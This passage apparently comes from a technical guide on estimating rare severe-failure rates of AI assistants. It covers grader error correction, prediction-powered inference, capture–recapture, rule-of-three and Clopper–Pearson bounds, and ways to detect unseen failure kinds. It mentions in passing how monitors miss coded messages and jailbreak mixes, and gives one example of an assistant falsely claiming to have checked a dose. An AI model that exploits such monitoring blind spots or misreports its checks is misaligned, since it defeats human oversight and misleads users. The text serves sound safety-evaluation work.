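The prompts in the substance tests also came from a single generator with the same instructions, so the small samples were fairly representative of the large ones. Real traffic is more varied. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines what happens when traffic contains a rare and dangerous kind of prompt, and splits the forecast's error into three main parts.

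- The rank term comes from chance. The fit treats the riskiest of 1,000 prompts as a one-in-1,001 prompt, but it may really be more or less unusual than that. With ten points, this usually pushes the forecast up, which may help explain why fewer than half of Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low.
- The curvature term appears if the true tail is not straight. The forecast is too low if risk rises faster than the line and too high if it rises more slowly.
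- The occupancy term appears if deployment contains a rare, risky kind of prompt that the test sample lacks. It always pushes the forecast down.

They also tested forecasts on WildChat prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest risk was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. An offensive first word is much less serious than a severe failure, but consistent underestimates are worrying for anyone who wants to use the forecast as a safety margin.

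Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its highest risks follow the line more closely. On the WildChat prompts, one version of this training reduced the squared error about threefold while barely changing the model. However, the training needs examples of the rare prompts, and they tested it only on new prompts of the same kinds as the training prompts.

In the running example, a sample of 1,000 random conversations has a 37% chance of containing no acute crisis. Suppose the measurements in the worked case came from a sample with no crises. The fitted curve puts the contribution of the riskiest 1% of prompts at 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, but crises alone contribute 10⁻⁵. A better fit would not correct this underestimate, because the elicitation probabilities of other conversations contain no information about how the assistant handles crises.

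Whether a single crisis prompt in the sample reveals the problem depends on how failures are spread across crisis prompts. If every crisis prompt fails 1% of the time, the sampled one will have an elicitation probability about a hundred times the next highest, and the evaluator will know to investigate crisis prompts. If 1% of crisis prompts always fail and the others never do, the sampled one will probably look safe. The prompts that always fail make up 0.001% of traffic, so 99% of samples of 1,000 conversations contain none of them.

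A sample of 1,000 crisis conversations would include about ten of these prompts, and the evaluator could count the failures without forecasting. To forecast rarer failures, the evaluator can fit a separate line to each scenario type, so that thousands of harmless conversations about cooking or spreadsheets do not determine the forecast for suicidal users.

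## Correcting for grader mistakes when failures are rare

The calculations so far have assumed that the grader is always right. Two numbers describe how a real grader falls short. Its sensitivity is the share of severe failures that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable answers that it flags by mistake. (Medical papers usually report specificity, which is one minus the false-alarm rate.)

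Suppose a language model grades two million random conversations from the running example, with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000. About 22 of the conversations contain a severe failure, and the grader flags about 20 of these. It also flags about 200 acceptable conversations. The resulting 220 flags give a raw failure rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, ten times the true rate, even though the grader is right 99.99% of the time.

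Write p for the true failure rate, r for the sensitivity, f for the false-alarm rate and g for the share of conversations flagged. Then

g = r·p + f·(1 − p)

Misses can only shrink the first term, which is never larger than p. The second term stays close to f even when failures are very rare. Dobi and colleagues note that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the grader has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about half of its flags are wrong. At Pinterest, they therefore tune the grader's instructions to minimise false alarms while keeping its sensitivity above a set minimum.

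Sampling more crisis conversations does not remove this bias, because the estimate still weights ordinary conversations by their 98.9% share of traffic. Under the Neyman allocation, the grader has a 70% chance of raising at least one false alarm among the 12,210 ordinary conversations. Each false alarm adds about seven times the true failure rate to the estimate.

### Subtracting the expected false alarms

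Solving the equation for p gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

p̂ = (ĝ − f)/(r − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the formula to language-model graders and adds a confidence interval. With 220 flags, the formula gives (1.1 × 10⁻⁴ − 10⁻⁴)/0.8999, or 1.11 × 10⁻⁵, which matches the true failure rate.

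A single test will usually be less accurate than this, because the number of flags typically varies by about 15 from test to test and only 20 of the flags are real failures. The corrected estimate therefore has a relative error of 74%, compared with 21% for a perfect grader. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes that the corrected failure rate is negative whenever the flag rate is below the false-alarm rate. This happens in about 8% of tests. With a random sample of only 20,000 conversations, 62% of corrected estimates would be zero or negative.

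| False-alarm rate | Flags in 2 million conversations | Share of flags that are real | Raw rate divided by true rate | Relative error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,020 | 1% | 91 | 225% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 220 | 9% | 9.9 | 74% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 40 | 50% | 1.8 | 32% |
| 1 in a million | 22 | 91% | 0.99 | 23% |

The last column assumes the evaluator knows the grader's error rates exactly. If the evaluator uses a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 but the real false-alarm rate is 10% lower, the corrected estimate is about zero. If it is 10% higher, the estimate is twice the true failure rate.

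Measuring the false-alarm rate to within 10% takes about 100 false alarms, so humans would have to check about a million acceptable conversations. To find that many, they would also come across about 11 severe failures. Counting those failures would estimate the failure rate with a relative error of 30% without a grader, while the corrected grader estimate would have a relative error of at least 100%.

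Published uses of the correction tend to involve events much more common than severe failures. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it to estimate how many pairs of items from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. Its classifier wrongly flagged three of 94 dissimilar pairs, a false-alarm rate of 3.2%, and the correction turned any flag rate below that into an estimate of zero.

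Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends checking Youden's J, which equals r − f, before trusting a corrected estimate. The estimate's variance grows as 1/J², so a grader with a low J is unreliable. But a high J is not enough when failures are rare. In the running example, the correction performs badly even though J is about 0.9, close to its maximum of 1. Comparing the false-alarm rate with the flag rate is more informative. Dobi and colleagues apply the correction once the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the example, the false-alarm rate is 91% of the flag rate, and the correction alone is too noisy to help much.

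### Reading every flag

Human time is better spent reading all 220 flags and keeping the 20 that are real. This gives a failure rate of 10⁻⁵, which is 10% too low because the reviewers never see the two failures that the grader missed. Dividing by the grader's sensitivity removes this bias on average. The relative error is then about 22%, down from 74%, because the reviewers remove the actual false alarms instead of subtracting an expected number.

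This two-stage review assumes that the reviewers judge the flags correctly and that the evaluator roughly knows the sensitivity, but it still works with modest errors in both. If the true sensitivity is 80% instead of 90%, the estimate is 11% too low. If reviewers wrongly confirm 1% of the false alarms, they add two failures to the count. The same reviewers could add much more error by reading all two million conversations, because a human false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 would again produce 200 false alarms.

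Two-stage review also works well with stratified sampling. In the Neyman allocation, the grader would raise about 37 flags in 20,000 conversations, and about 35 of them would be real failures.

If the grader misses most failures, however, the evaluator learns very little from reading its flags. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders in *Catching One in Five*. In a batch of 100 test conversations, its automatic check flagged none, while human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. Reading flags would have found none of these defects, and the Rogan–Gladen correction cannot recover a failure rate from zero flags.

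In a larger set of 220 conversations, the grader noted a suspected bug in 125. But it could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of its 114 notes about order confirmations and shopping carts under brand voice. These scores had no effect on the automatic check, because only crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules could make a conversation fail. The company's test conversations deliberately over-represented complicated orders, so the check might do better on ordinary traffic. Still, an evaluator can easily avoid overlooking bugs the grader has noted by giving it a category for every kind of severe failure and reading its notes as well as its verdicts.

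### Looking for missed failures

The evaluator needs to find missed failures to measure sensitivity, but random checks would rarely find any. The roughly two million unflagged conversations contain about 2.2 severe failures, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain about 0.01 on average. Ninety-nine out of 100 such samples would contain none. The remaining one would contain a failure that counts as 200 when scaled up to all unflagged conversations, and the estimated failure rate would rise from 10⁻⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴.

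If the grader gives each conversation a score, reviewers can start with those just below the threshold for a flag. Suppose the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged conversations contain 80% of the missed failures. Reviewers who read all 10,000 have an 83% chance of finding at least one, and the total count will be about 2% too low on average. This assumes that the grader gave most of the failures it missed fairly high scores. It does not help when, for example, a suicidal user writes in a private code and the grader scores the conversation as small talk.

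An evaluator can also measure sensitivity by mixing conversations with confirmed severe failures into the grader's queue. If the grader flags 270 of 300 planted failures, its sensitivity to them is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 86% to 93%. This result applies to real failures only if the planted ones are equally hard to spot. Suppose the planted failures are all explicit, but half of the real ones involve indirect language and the grader catches 30% of those. Its sensitivity to real failures is then 60%, and an evaluator who divides the detected failure rate by 90% gets an estimate that is a third too low.

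In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) built graders to find flaws in AI tests, such as answers that the model could look up. Their development transcripts contained few clear examples, so they altered some tasks to create more. They used these planted cases to improve the graders but left them out of the final measurement of the graders' performance.

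A second, independent grader can also find failures that the first one missed. Suppose reviewers confirm 20 failures flagged by the first grader and 18 flagged by the second, with 16 flagged by both. The first grader caught 16 of the second grader's 18, which suggests that it catches 16/18 of all failures, so the estimated total is 20 × 18/16, or 22.5. Ecologists and epidemiologists call this method capture–recapture. *Counting the Uncounted* (Rafe and Das, 2026) discusses the two assumptions that fail most often, which are that the sources are independent and that every case is equally easy to catch. Two language models may well miss the same indirectly worded failures, which makes their flags overlap too much and the estimated total too low.

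Rafe and Das searched 5,018,079 Texas police reports on car crashes for mentions of pregnancy. A keyword search picked out 6,840 reports, and a language model confirmed 5,333 of them. They also ran the model on 499,306 of the reports the keyword search had not picked out. After people checked a sample, a Rogan–Gladen correction gave an estimated total of 5,467, with a 95% interval of 5,306 to 5,577.

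The correction worked well because 78% of the reports from the keyword search were real cases, so a few false alarms hardly mattered. False alarms were a bigger concern in the search for misses. The 134 additional cases were about one in 37,000 of the remaining reports, so a false-alarm rate of that size would be enough to produce all of them. Pregnancy mentions were also about 100 times as common as the severe failures in the running example. An evaluator who uses a second grader to look for missed failures therefore needs humans to confirm what it finds.

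### Combining many machine labels with few human ones

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses a random sample of human labels to correct the average of a much larger set of machine labels. If the grader labels N conversations and humans also label n others, the estimate is

p̂ = (share of the N flagged) + (average of human label minus machine label over the n)

The method does not require knowing the grader's error rates. If the human labels are right and both sets come from the same distribution, the estimate is unbiased no matter how bad the grader is, but it can be very imprecise.

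In the running example, suppose the grader labels two million conversations and humans label another 20,000. The human-labelled set contains about two false alarms on average, and each lowers the estimate by 5 × 10⁻⁵. If the set contains no real failures, the estimate is 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ with no false alarms and −9 × 10⁻⁵ with four. The relative error is about 640%, compared with 212% if the evaluator used only the human labels.

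*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI has lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. Its formulas give the same ranking here, but both methods do much worse than using the human labels alone. The variance is about nine times as high with PPI and 11 times as high with Rogan–Gladen, if the error rates come from the same human-labelled set.

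A tuned version, PPI++, limits the damage by giving the machine labels a weight λ:

p̂ = (human failure rate in the n) + λ × (machine flag rate in the N − machine flag rate in the n)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the grader, and setting it to 1 gives plain PPI. The best value in the example is about 0.09, which is the share of flags that are real. With the best λ, the variance is never higher than for human labels alone, but it can fall by at most a fraction ρ², the squared correlation between human and machine labels. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, give the formula:

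ρ² = (r − f)²·p(1 − p)/[g(1 − g)]

In the running example this is about 0.08, so even unlimited machine labels would only reduce the relative error from 212% to 203%. The evaluator also has to estimate λ. In the 80% of tests where the human-labelled conversations contain no failures, the estimated λ is zero and so is the estimated failure rate.

The gain is much larger when machine and human labels agree more closely. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculates how many human reviews a study needs. With ρ² = 0.7, 65 human reviews and 2,000 machine labels give as precise an estimate as 200 human reviews alone. With the running example's ρ² of 0.08, no number of machine labels could replace more than 16 of the 200 human reviews.

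### Applying the correction within scenario types

The correlation is low mainly because most conversations belong to a scenario type where failures are very rare. Stratified PPI makes a separate correction in each scenario type, with its own λ, and combines the results as in stratified sampling. If the grader has the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate in every type, ρ² is 0.89 for crises, 0.43 for medication questions and 0.0008 for ordinary use. The grader can therefore replace most human labels for crises but almost none for ordinary conversations.

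If humans label the 20,000 conversations in the Neyman allocation and the grader labels an unlimited number of others, stratified PPI reduces the relative error from 33% to 28%. The improvement is modest because most of the remaining variance comes from ordinary use.

Human labels need not be a simple random sample either. In Kim's recommended estimator, humans review conversation i with a known probability πᵢ. Each review adds (human label − machine label)/πᵢ to the machine label, and unreviewed conversations keep their machine labels. If humans review every flagged conversation, πᵢ is 1 for those conversations and all false alarms are removed. The random search for misses is the same estimator with a πᵢ of about 1/200 for unflagged conversations. It is unbiased, but its relative error is 97% because each miss found counts as about 200 failures. An evaluator would usually do better to accept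 the small bias from misses and estimate the sensitivity separately.

Most of the recent evidence for PPI comes from settings where failures are common. Merad, Martinon and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, tested their software on 568 conversations. Experts considered 52.5% of them unsafe, while the grader considered about 65.5% unsafe. With 100 expert labels, the confidence intervals from PPI++ and its stratified version contained the true rate as often as their stated confidence level required, while those based only on the grader's labels rarely did. This shows that PPI can correct a substantial bias, at least when about 52 of every 100 labelled conversations are failures.

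Shen and colleagues reduce the variance further by restricting the grader's error rates to a plausible range. On a dataset of unsafe answers, this cut the mean squared error by about 9%. The reduction was more than 30% when they also grouped answers by the grader's confidence and had few human labels. If the assumed range is wrong, the estimate is biased. Their analysis implies that in the running example, an error in the assumed false-alarm rate would cause about 90,000 times as much bias as an error of the same size in the assumed sensitivity.

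Some of the reported gains may also be available without PPI. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, divided answers into ten groups by the grader's score and sampled answers for human labelling from every group in proportion to its size. This sampling already provided most of the benefit of using the scores, so even the best possible fixed linear correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1.00% to 5.27%.

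Moving human labels to the groups where the grader seemed least certain was riskier. Across 19 question-answering systems, the change in error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the grader was almost certain about a group of answers, but only 77% of them were good, and the rule cut that group's human labels from 25 to five. The grader was making ordinary judgements of quality and evidence, not looking for severe failures, but one that is wrongly certain a coded message is harmless could divert reviews away from it in the same way.

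### Error rates that vary between conversations and models

A grader is likely to raise more false alarms in dangerous scenario types. At Pinterest, experts usually find that wrongly flagged content is borderline rather than harmless, and conversations about suicide will produce many more borderline answers than conversations about spreadsheets.

Suppose the grader's false-alarm rate is 1% in crises and 0.009% elsewhere, which still averages one in 10,000. An evaluator who uses this average for every scenario type will estimate that the assistant fails in 2.1% of crises, twice the true rate. Once the estimates are weighted, the one for ordinary use will be negative by almost as much as the one for crises is too high, so the two errors cancel in the overall rate. But if the evaluator sets the negative estimate to zero, the overall estimate doubles.

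Dobi and colleagues avoid such errors by drawing their validation sample with the same known probabilities as the main sample. A set of difficult examples chosen for convenience would greatly overstate the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic. Kim recommends more human reviews where the grader predicts human judgements poorly. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and language models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 qualities, where 1 means perfect agreement. In Kim's examples, varying the number of reviews this way reduced the total needed by up to 12.9%.

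A grader's error rates can also change from one tested model to the next. When Fiedler had Mistral Large grade biology answers, its J was 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for those from Qwen 2.5 7B. Correcting one model's score with error rates measured on another can reverse a comparison, and in one of Fiedler's tests it favoured the wrong model with high confidence. Biology mistakes are common, but the same problem could affect a safety test if a new assistant's failures are rarer and better worded than its predecessor's. The developer should plant fresh failures from the new model before reusing an old estimate of sensitivity.

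### When reviewers disagree or see different evidence

Human reviewers make mistakes too. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently check 80 conversations with the ordering agent. One found 15 defects and the other found nine, with eight in common. They agreed on 90% of the conversations, mostly ones where neither found a defect. The capture–recapture estimate of the total is about 17 defects (15 × 9/8), which would mean the second reviewer found only about half.

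Disagreement over severity changes the estimate. Suppose two reviewers read the 220 flags, both call 15 of them severe, and only one calls another ten severe. Counting only the agreed cases gives a failure rate of 8.3 × 10⁻⁶, while counting all 25 gives 1.39 × 10⁻⁵. The assistant would meet a limit of one in 100,000 only under the first count. Grading more conversations would not resolve the disagreement, because the reviewers use different thresholds for what counts as severe.

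Mohl and colleagues used a four-point scale that separates possible violations, clear violations and clear violations that affect the result. Their reviewers discussed ambiguous cases until they agreed on a single label for each. The evaluator should also keep the original ratings and report the rate with and without the disputed cases, which takes little extra work when there are so few real failures.

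Some failures are visible only in the assistant's reasoning. For example, an assistant might say it checked a dose against official guidance when its reasoning shows it made the figure up. Suppose the grader can read the reasoning but the human reviewers cannot, and five of the 20 correctly flagged failures are like this. The reviewers will reject those five, which lowers the estimated failure rate by a quarter and makes the grader look less accurate than it is.

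Reviewers therefore need the same record as the grader, and the definition of a severe failure must specify whether reasoning alone can count. Merad and colleagues note that checking the reasoning as well as the outcome costs several dollars per case in fields such as healthcare and law. At $5 per case, reviewing the 220 flags would cost $1,100, and labelling 20,000 random conversations would cost $100,000.

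## Upper bounds and failure types nobody has seen

In the running example, 80% of random tests with 20,000 conversations contain no severe failures, so the developer can't conclude from a clean test that the assistant never fails. The developer can still rule out high failure rates, because they would probably have produced at least one failure.

If the failure rate is p, the chance that n independent conversations are all safe is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean test 5% of the time satisfies

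(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ ln 20/n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it to surgeons who have not yet had a particular complication, as long as n is above 30. For 20,000 clean conversations, the upper limit is 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, about fourteen times the assistant's true rate.

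The limit has a confidence level of 95%, meaning that the method gives a limit below the true rate in at most 5% of tests. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a formula that works for other confidence levels. In the version above, the evaluator replaces 0.05 with the chosen error probability. A published limit means little without its confidence level, because the same clean test gives a limit of 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ at 99% confidence and 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ at 50%. *Driving to Safety*, by Kalra and Paddock, reports that the car industry sometimes uses the 50% level for components.

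An upper limit is also a poor substitute for an estimate. Drug companies use 3/n for side effects that never appeared in their trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make some of them look more common than they are. Comparing limits can be just as misleading. Reichherzer and colleagues note that 2,000 runs of a model typically produce no failure. If there are no failures before or after fine-tuning, the limit is 0.15% both times, so comparing the limits can't show whether fine-tuning made failures rarer.

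A developer needs about 300,000 test conversations without a failure to support a claim that an assistant fails less than once in 100,000 conversations. Many assistants that meet this limit would not pass the test. For example, an assistant that fails once in 200,000 conversations has only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 without a failure.

### Tests that find a few failures

The Clopper–Pearson limit extends the same reasoning to tests that find x failures. It is the rate p at which a test would find x or fewer failures exactly 5% of the time:

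Σₖ₌₀ˣ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.05

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n conversations fail. With x = 0, the formula reduces to the rule of three. The table compares the formula with the textbook limit, which adds 1.645 standard errors to the estimate.

| Failures in 20,000 conversations | Estimated rate | Textbook 95% limit | Clopper–Pearson 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
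| 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 30 | 1.50 × 10⁻³ | 1.95 × 10⁻³ | 2.03 × 10⁻³ |

The textbook limit fails because its standard error comes from the same count as the estimate. When a test finds too few failures by chance, both numbers are too low. For example, if the true rate were 1.35 × 10⁻⁴, a quarter of tests would find at most one failure, and the textbook limit would be too low in all of them.

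Kalra and Paddock use the textbook method only when they expect more than 30 failures, which would take 2.7 million random conversations in the running example. The Clopper–Pearson limit works for any count, but it is often higher than necessary. In the example it can never be lower than 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, so it is above the true rate in every test rather than in the nominal 95% of tests.

### Repeated users and repeated tests

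These limits assume that the conversations are independent. Suppose the 20,000 conversations come from 2,000 pilot users with ten conversations each. Suppose also that one user in 5,000 is in a situation where the assistant always fails, and that it never fails with anyone else. The failure rate is then 2 × 10⁻⁴, above the limit that a test with no failures would give.

If the conversations were independent, an assistant this bad would produce a test with no failures only 2% of the time. In this pilot, the chance is 67%, because the pilot probably includes none of the affected users. The evaluator can safely conclude only that the assistant fails with fewer than 3/2,000, or 0.15%, of users. Drawing conversations at random from millions of users largely avoids this problem, since few people will appear twice.

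The guarantee also holds only if the evaluator chooses the size of the test in advance and reports the result whatever it is. The upper limit falls as safe answers accumulate and jumps at each failure, so an evaluator who watches it can stop when it is low. Similarly, a developer can change the assistant after each failed test and test it again until it passes. If the changes have no effect, an assistant with a true failure rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ still has a 23% chance of passing at least one of five tests of 20,000 conversations (1 − 0.95⁵).

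Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that a faulty repair can reduce reliability by any amount, and that only another long run without failures can show that it did not. If the developer plans for up to five tests, it can allow a 1% chance of error in each, which keeps the total chance of error within 5%. The upper bound on the failure rate after a test with no failures is then 4.6/n, or 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ for n = 20,000.

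### A better estimate with a weaker guarantee

The Neyman allocation, which grades thousands of crises instead of 20, reduces the relative error from 212% to 33%. Without further assumptions, however, it gives a weaker upper limit.

An evaluator can calculate a separate limit for each scenario type, multiply each limit by that type's share of traffic, and add the results. The chance that at least one of the three limits is wrong is at most the sum of their error probabilities, so each is allowed a third of the 5%, or 1/60. For a type with no failures, the limit is then (ln 60)/n instead of (ln 20)/n. The next table shows a typical result.

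| Scenario type | Conversations graded | Failures | Limit within the type | Contribution to the overall limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 12,210 | 0 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Medication questions | 3,905 | 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Acute crises | 3,885 | 39 | 1.4 × 10⁻² | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |

The overall upper bound is 3.6 × 10⁻⁴, more than twice the bound from 20,000 random conversations with no failures. Ordinary use accounts for 93% of the overall bound, although the test found no failures there.

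This test gives an estimated failure rate of 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ and a textbook upper limit of 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. The test found more than 30 failures, which makes the limit look trustworthy, but all of them were in crises. If the assistant also failed in one of every 10,000 ordinary conversations, the ordinary sample would still have a 29% chance of containing no failures. The overall rate in that case would be 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, almost nine times the textbook limit.

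The overall limit is weak partly because it adds three separate limits, and all three rates are unlikely to be that high at once. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining rule-of-three limits gives a result even more pessimistic than the individual limits. The evaluator can reduce this effect by assigning most of the allowed error to ordinary use. Assigning 4.8% to ordinary use and 0.1% to each of the other two lowers the overall limit to 2.8 × 10⁻⁴.

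The rest of the weakness is unavoidable. Suppose a stratified test finds no failures in any type. The worst case consistent with this result puts all the failures in the type where each graded conversation represents the most traffic, so the joint limit is approximately

3 × (largest value of Wₕ/nₕ)

where Wₕ is the type's share of traffic and nₕ its sample size. This is smallest when the sample is proportional to traffic, and it then equals 3/n. No other division of the 20,000 conversations can guarantee a rate below 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. For risk-weighted sampling, the corresponding limit is 3/n times the largest weight. With 10% natural traffic, the largest weight can be 10, which gives a limit of 1.5 × 10⁻³.

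### Evidence about ordinary use

To get a tighter limit from the Neyman design, the evaluator needs other evidence that ordinary conversations rarely fail. The most useful source is probably the previous model's record. Suppose the developer monitored three million of that model's ordinary conversations and found no severe failures. With an allowed error of 1/60, the previous model's failure rate in ordinary conversations is at most 1.4 × 10⁻⁶. If the new model's rate is at most three times as high, the overall limit falls from 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁵.

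The factor of three is an assumption, and the new model's test is too small to check it. Williams and colleagues published real rates for nine kinds of forbidden content across three model changes. The rate rose more than threefold in four of the 27 comparisons, and the largest increase was about 18-fold, for extremism, which started from a very low rate. Allowing for an increase that large gives an overall limit of 4.9 × 10⁻⁵, still about a third of the limit from a clean random test.

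The evaluator could also argue that some conversations offer no opportunity for a severe failure. If this were true of 90% of ordinary use, the evaluator could draw all 12,210 ordinary conversations from the other 10%, and the overall limit would be 5.8 × 10⁻⁵. But a suicidal user who writes in code may appear to be chatting about shapes and colours, so the evaluator would need good evidence that the excluded conversations are harmless.

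Bayesian statistics offers a way to combine such evidence with the test. The evaluator describes their beliefs before the test as a probability distribution over the failure rate, called the prior, and updates it with the results. One simple family of priors has the same effect as adding b imaginary clean conversations. After n real ones, the evaluator is 95% sure that the rate is below about

3/(b + n)

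With b = 1, every failure rate is equally likely beforehand, and the result is almost identical to the rule of three. The Jeffreys prior, another common way to express ignorance, gives about 1.9/n. After 20,000 clean random conversations, the two limits differ (1.5 × 10⁻⁴ and 9.6 × 10⁻⁵), although neither prior contains any real information about the assistant. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that evaluators should use what they know instead of choosing a prior to appear cautious, and should report the whole posterior distribution.

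If the evaluator counts each of the old model's three million clean conversations as a full test of the new model, the limit for ordinary use is 1.0 × 10⁻⁶. The 12,210 new conversations lower it by only 0.4%, so the limit depends almost entirely on the assumption that the two models behave alike. Counting each old conversation as a tenth of a new one would raise the limit to 9.6 × 10⁻⁶. Littlewood and Strigini point out that no convincing measure of similarity between software products exists, so the evaluator has little basis for choosing between these values.

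They give an extreme example of a conclusion that depends mostly on the prior. A program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and an observer concludes that it has an even chance of running for another million. Under one fairly weak prior that leads to this conclusion, the observer must have believed before the test that the program had a 46% chance of running that long.

### Sound bounds for language models

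Two recent projects calculate guaranteed bounds for language models, but on quantities other than the severe-failure rate. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to a single fixed prompt, so the only randomness is in the model's choice of words.

The paper first applies the Clopper–Pearson method to repeated answers, then introduces a lower bound that has no sampling error.

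1. Treat the possible answers as a tree in which each branch adds one token and has a known probability.
2. Extend the branch that seems most promising, based on its probability and on how closely the model's internal activity resembles its activity during harmful answers.
3. If the text so far is already harmful, add the probability of reaching that point to the total and stop extending the branch.
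4. Repeat until the computing budget runs out.

For example, if the model chooses a first token with probability 1% and then a second with probability 0.1%, and those two tokens together are already harmful, the total rises by 10⁻⁵. If the automatic check for harm is correct and later text cannot make a harmful text harmless, the total never exceeds the true probability of harm, even when the search is badly guided, because it includes only branches that have already turned harmful.

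The bounds can be extremely loose. In one test, Phi-4, a Microsoft model, was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, and an answer counted as harmful if it named any of three chemicals. With the model's normal randomness, the new method's lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer was between 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ and 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. Ordinary sampling with the same budget gave an upper limit of 26% to 28%. In another test, 8.6% of Llama-3.1-8B's sampled answers counted as harmful. Clopper–Pearson gave a lower limit of 2.4%, while the new method gave only 4 × 10⁻⁹.

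Each method was limited to about 1,000 generated tokens, enough for only about a dozen answers to the Phi-4 prompt. An experiment with several settings took about an hour on one high-end graphics processor. The new method also needs access to the model's word probabilities and internal activity.

A positive lower bound proves that a harmful answer is possible, but it cannot show that an assistant is safe, because the unexplored branches could all be harmful. To guarantee a harm probability below 10⁻⁵, an evaluator would have to show that branches with at least 99.999% of the probability are harmless. Nazeri and colleagues plan to extend their method from single prompts to distributions of prompts.

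*Lumos* (2025) also varies the input, combining each of ten prompts with 50 randomly sampled jailbreaks, and calculates a guaranteed range for the probability of safe behaviour. For the median prompt, the guaranteed minimum was 57% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 77% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Even the highest minimum, 79%, allows unsafe behaviour up to 21% of the time. With only 50 independent samples, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 6% even if no failures occur. The guarantee applies only to the chosen mix of jailbreaks, which may differ greatly from what users send.

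### New kinds of failure

The rule of three covers every kind of failure, including kinds nobody has seen, as long as the grader would recognise them. But a grader that checks a fixed list of categories may miss a new kind. Before auditing GPT-5.4's real traffic, Williams and colleagues therefore calculated how common a new kind of misbehaviour would have to be for them to find it reliably.

They assumed that the audit would find any new kind that occurred at least ten times in the sample. They also assumed that there were at most ten new kinds, and allowed a total error of 5%, or 0.5% for each. If a kind of misbehaviour has rate θ, the number of times it occurs in N sampled turns follows a binomial distribution. The detection threshold is the smallest θ for which

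P(fewer than 10 occurrences in N turns) ≤ 0.05/10 = 0.005

For a rare event, this requires an expected count of about 20. The sample had about 700,000 turns, so the threshold is 20/700,000, or 2.86 × 10⁻⁵. With 200,000 turns, it would be 10⁻⁴.

The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour, so if the assumptions hold, Williams and colleagues can say with 95% confidence that none occurred in more than about one in 35,000 turns. Severe failures could easily be rarer. A new kind that occurred as often as all the running example's failures combined would appear about eight times on average in 700,000 turns, with only a 26% chance of appearing at least ten times.

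Allowing for 100 new kinds instead of ten would raise the threshold only to 3.4 × 10⁻⁵. The assumption that the audit never misses a kind with ten or more occurrences matters much more. If the audit misses one in ten such kinds, the chance of overlooking a particular new kind is at least 10%, twice the error allowed for all ten together. The calculator-hacking case is still the only evidence for the audit's sensitivity.

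The threshold also applies to each kind of failure separately, so ten new kinds just below it could together affect almost 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ of turns. Ordinary software can contain many rare faults at once. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time.

Good–Turing estimation addresses the combined rate of all unseen kinds. I. J. Good published the method in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. If N₁ kinds of failure appear exactly once in n random conversations, the estimated chance that the next conversation contains a kind not yet seen is

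N₁/n

This is because, if one of the n conversations is removed at random, the probability that it contains a kind of failure absent from all the others is N₁/n, since that kind must have appeared exactly once. The conversations are a random sample, so the removed one could equally well have been the next to arrive.

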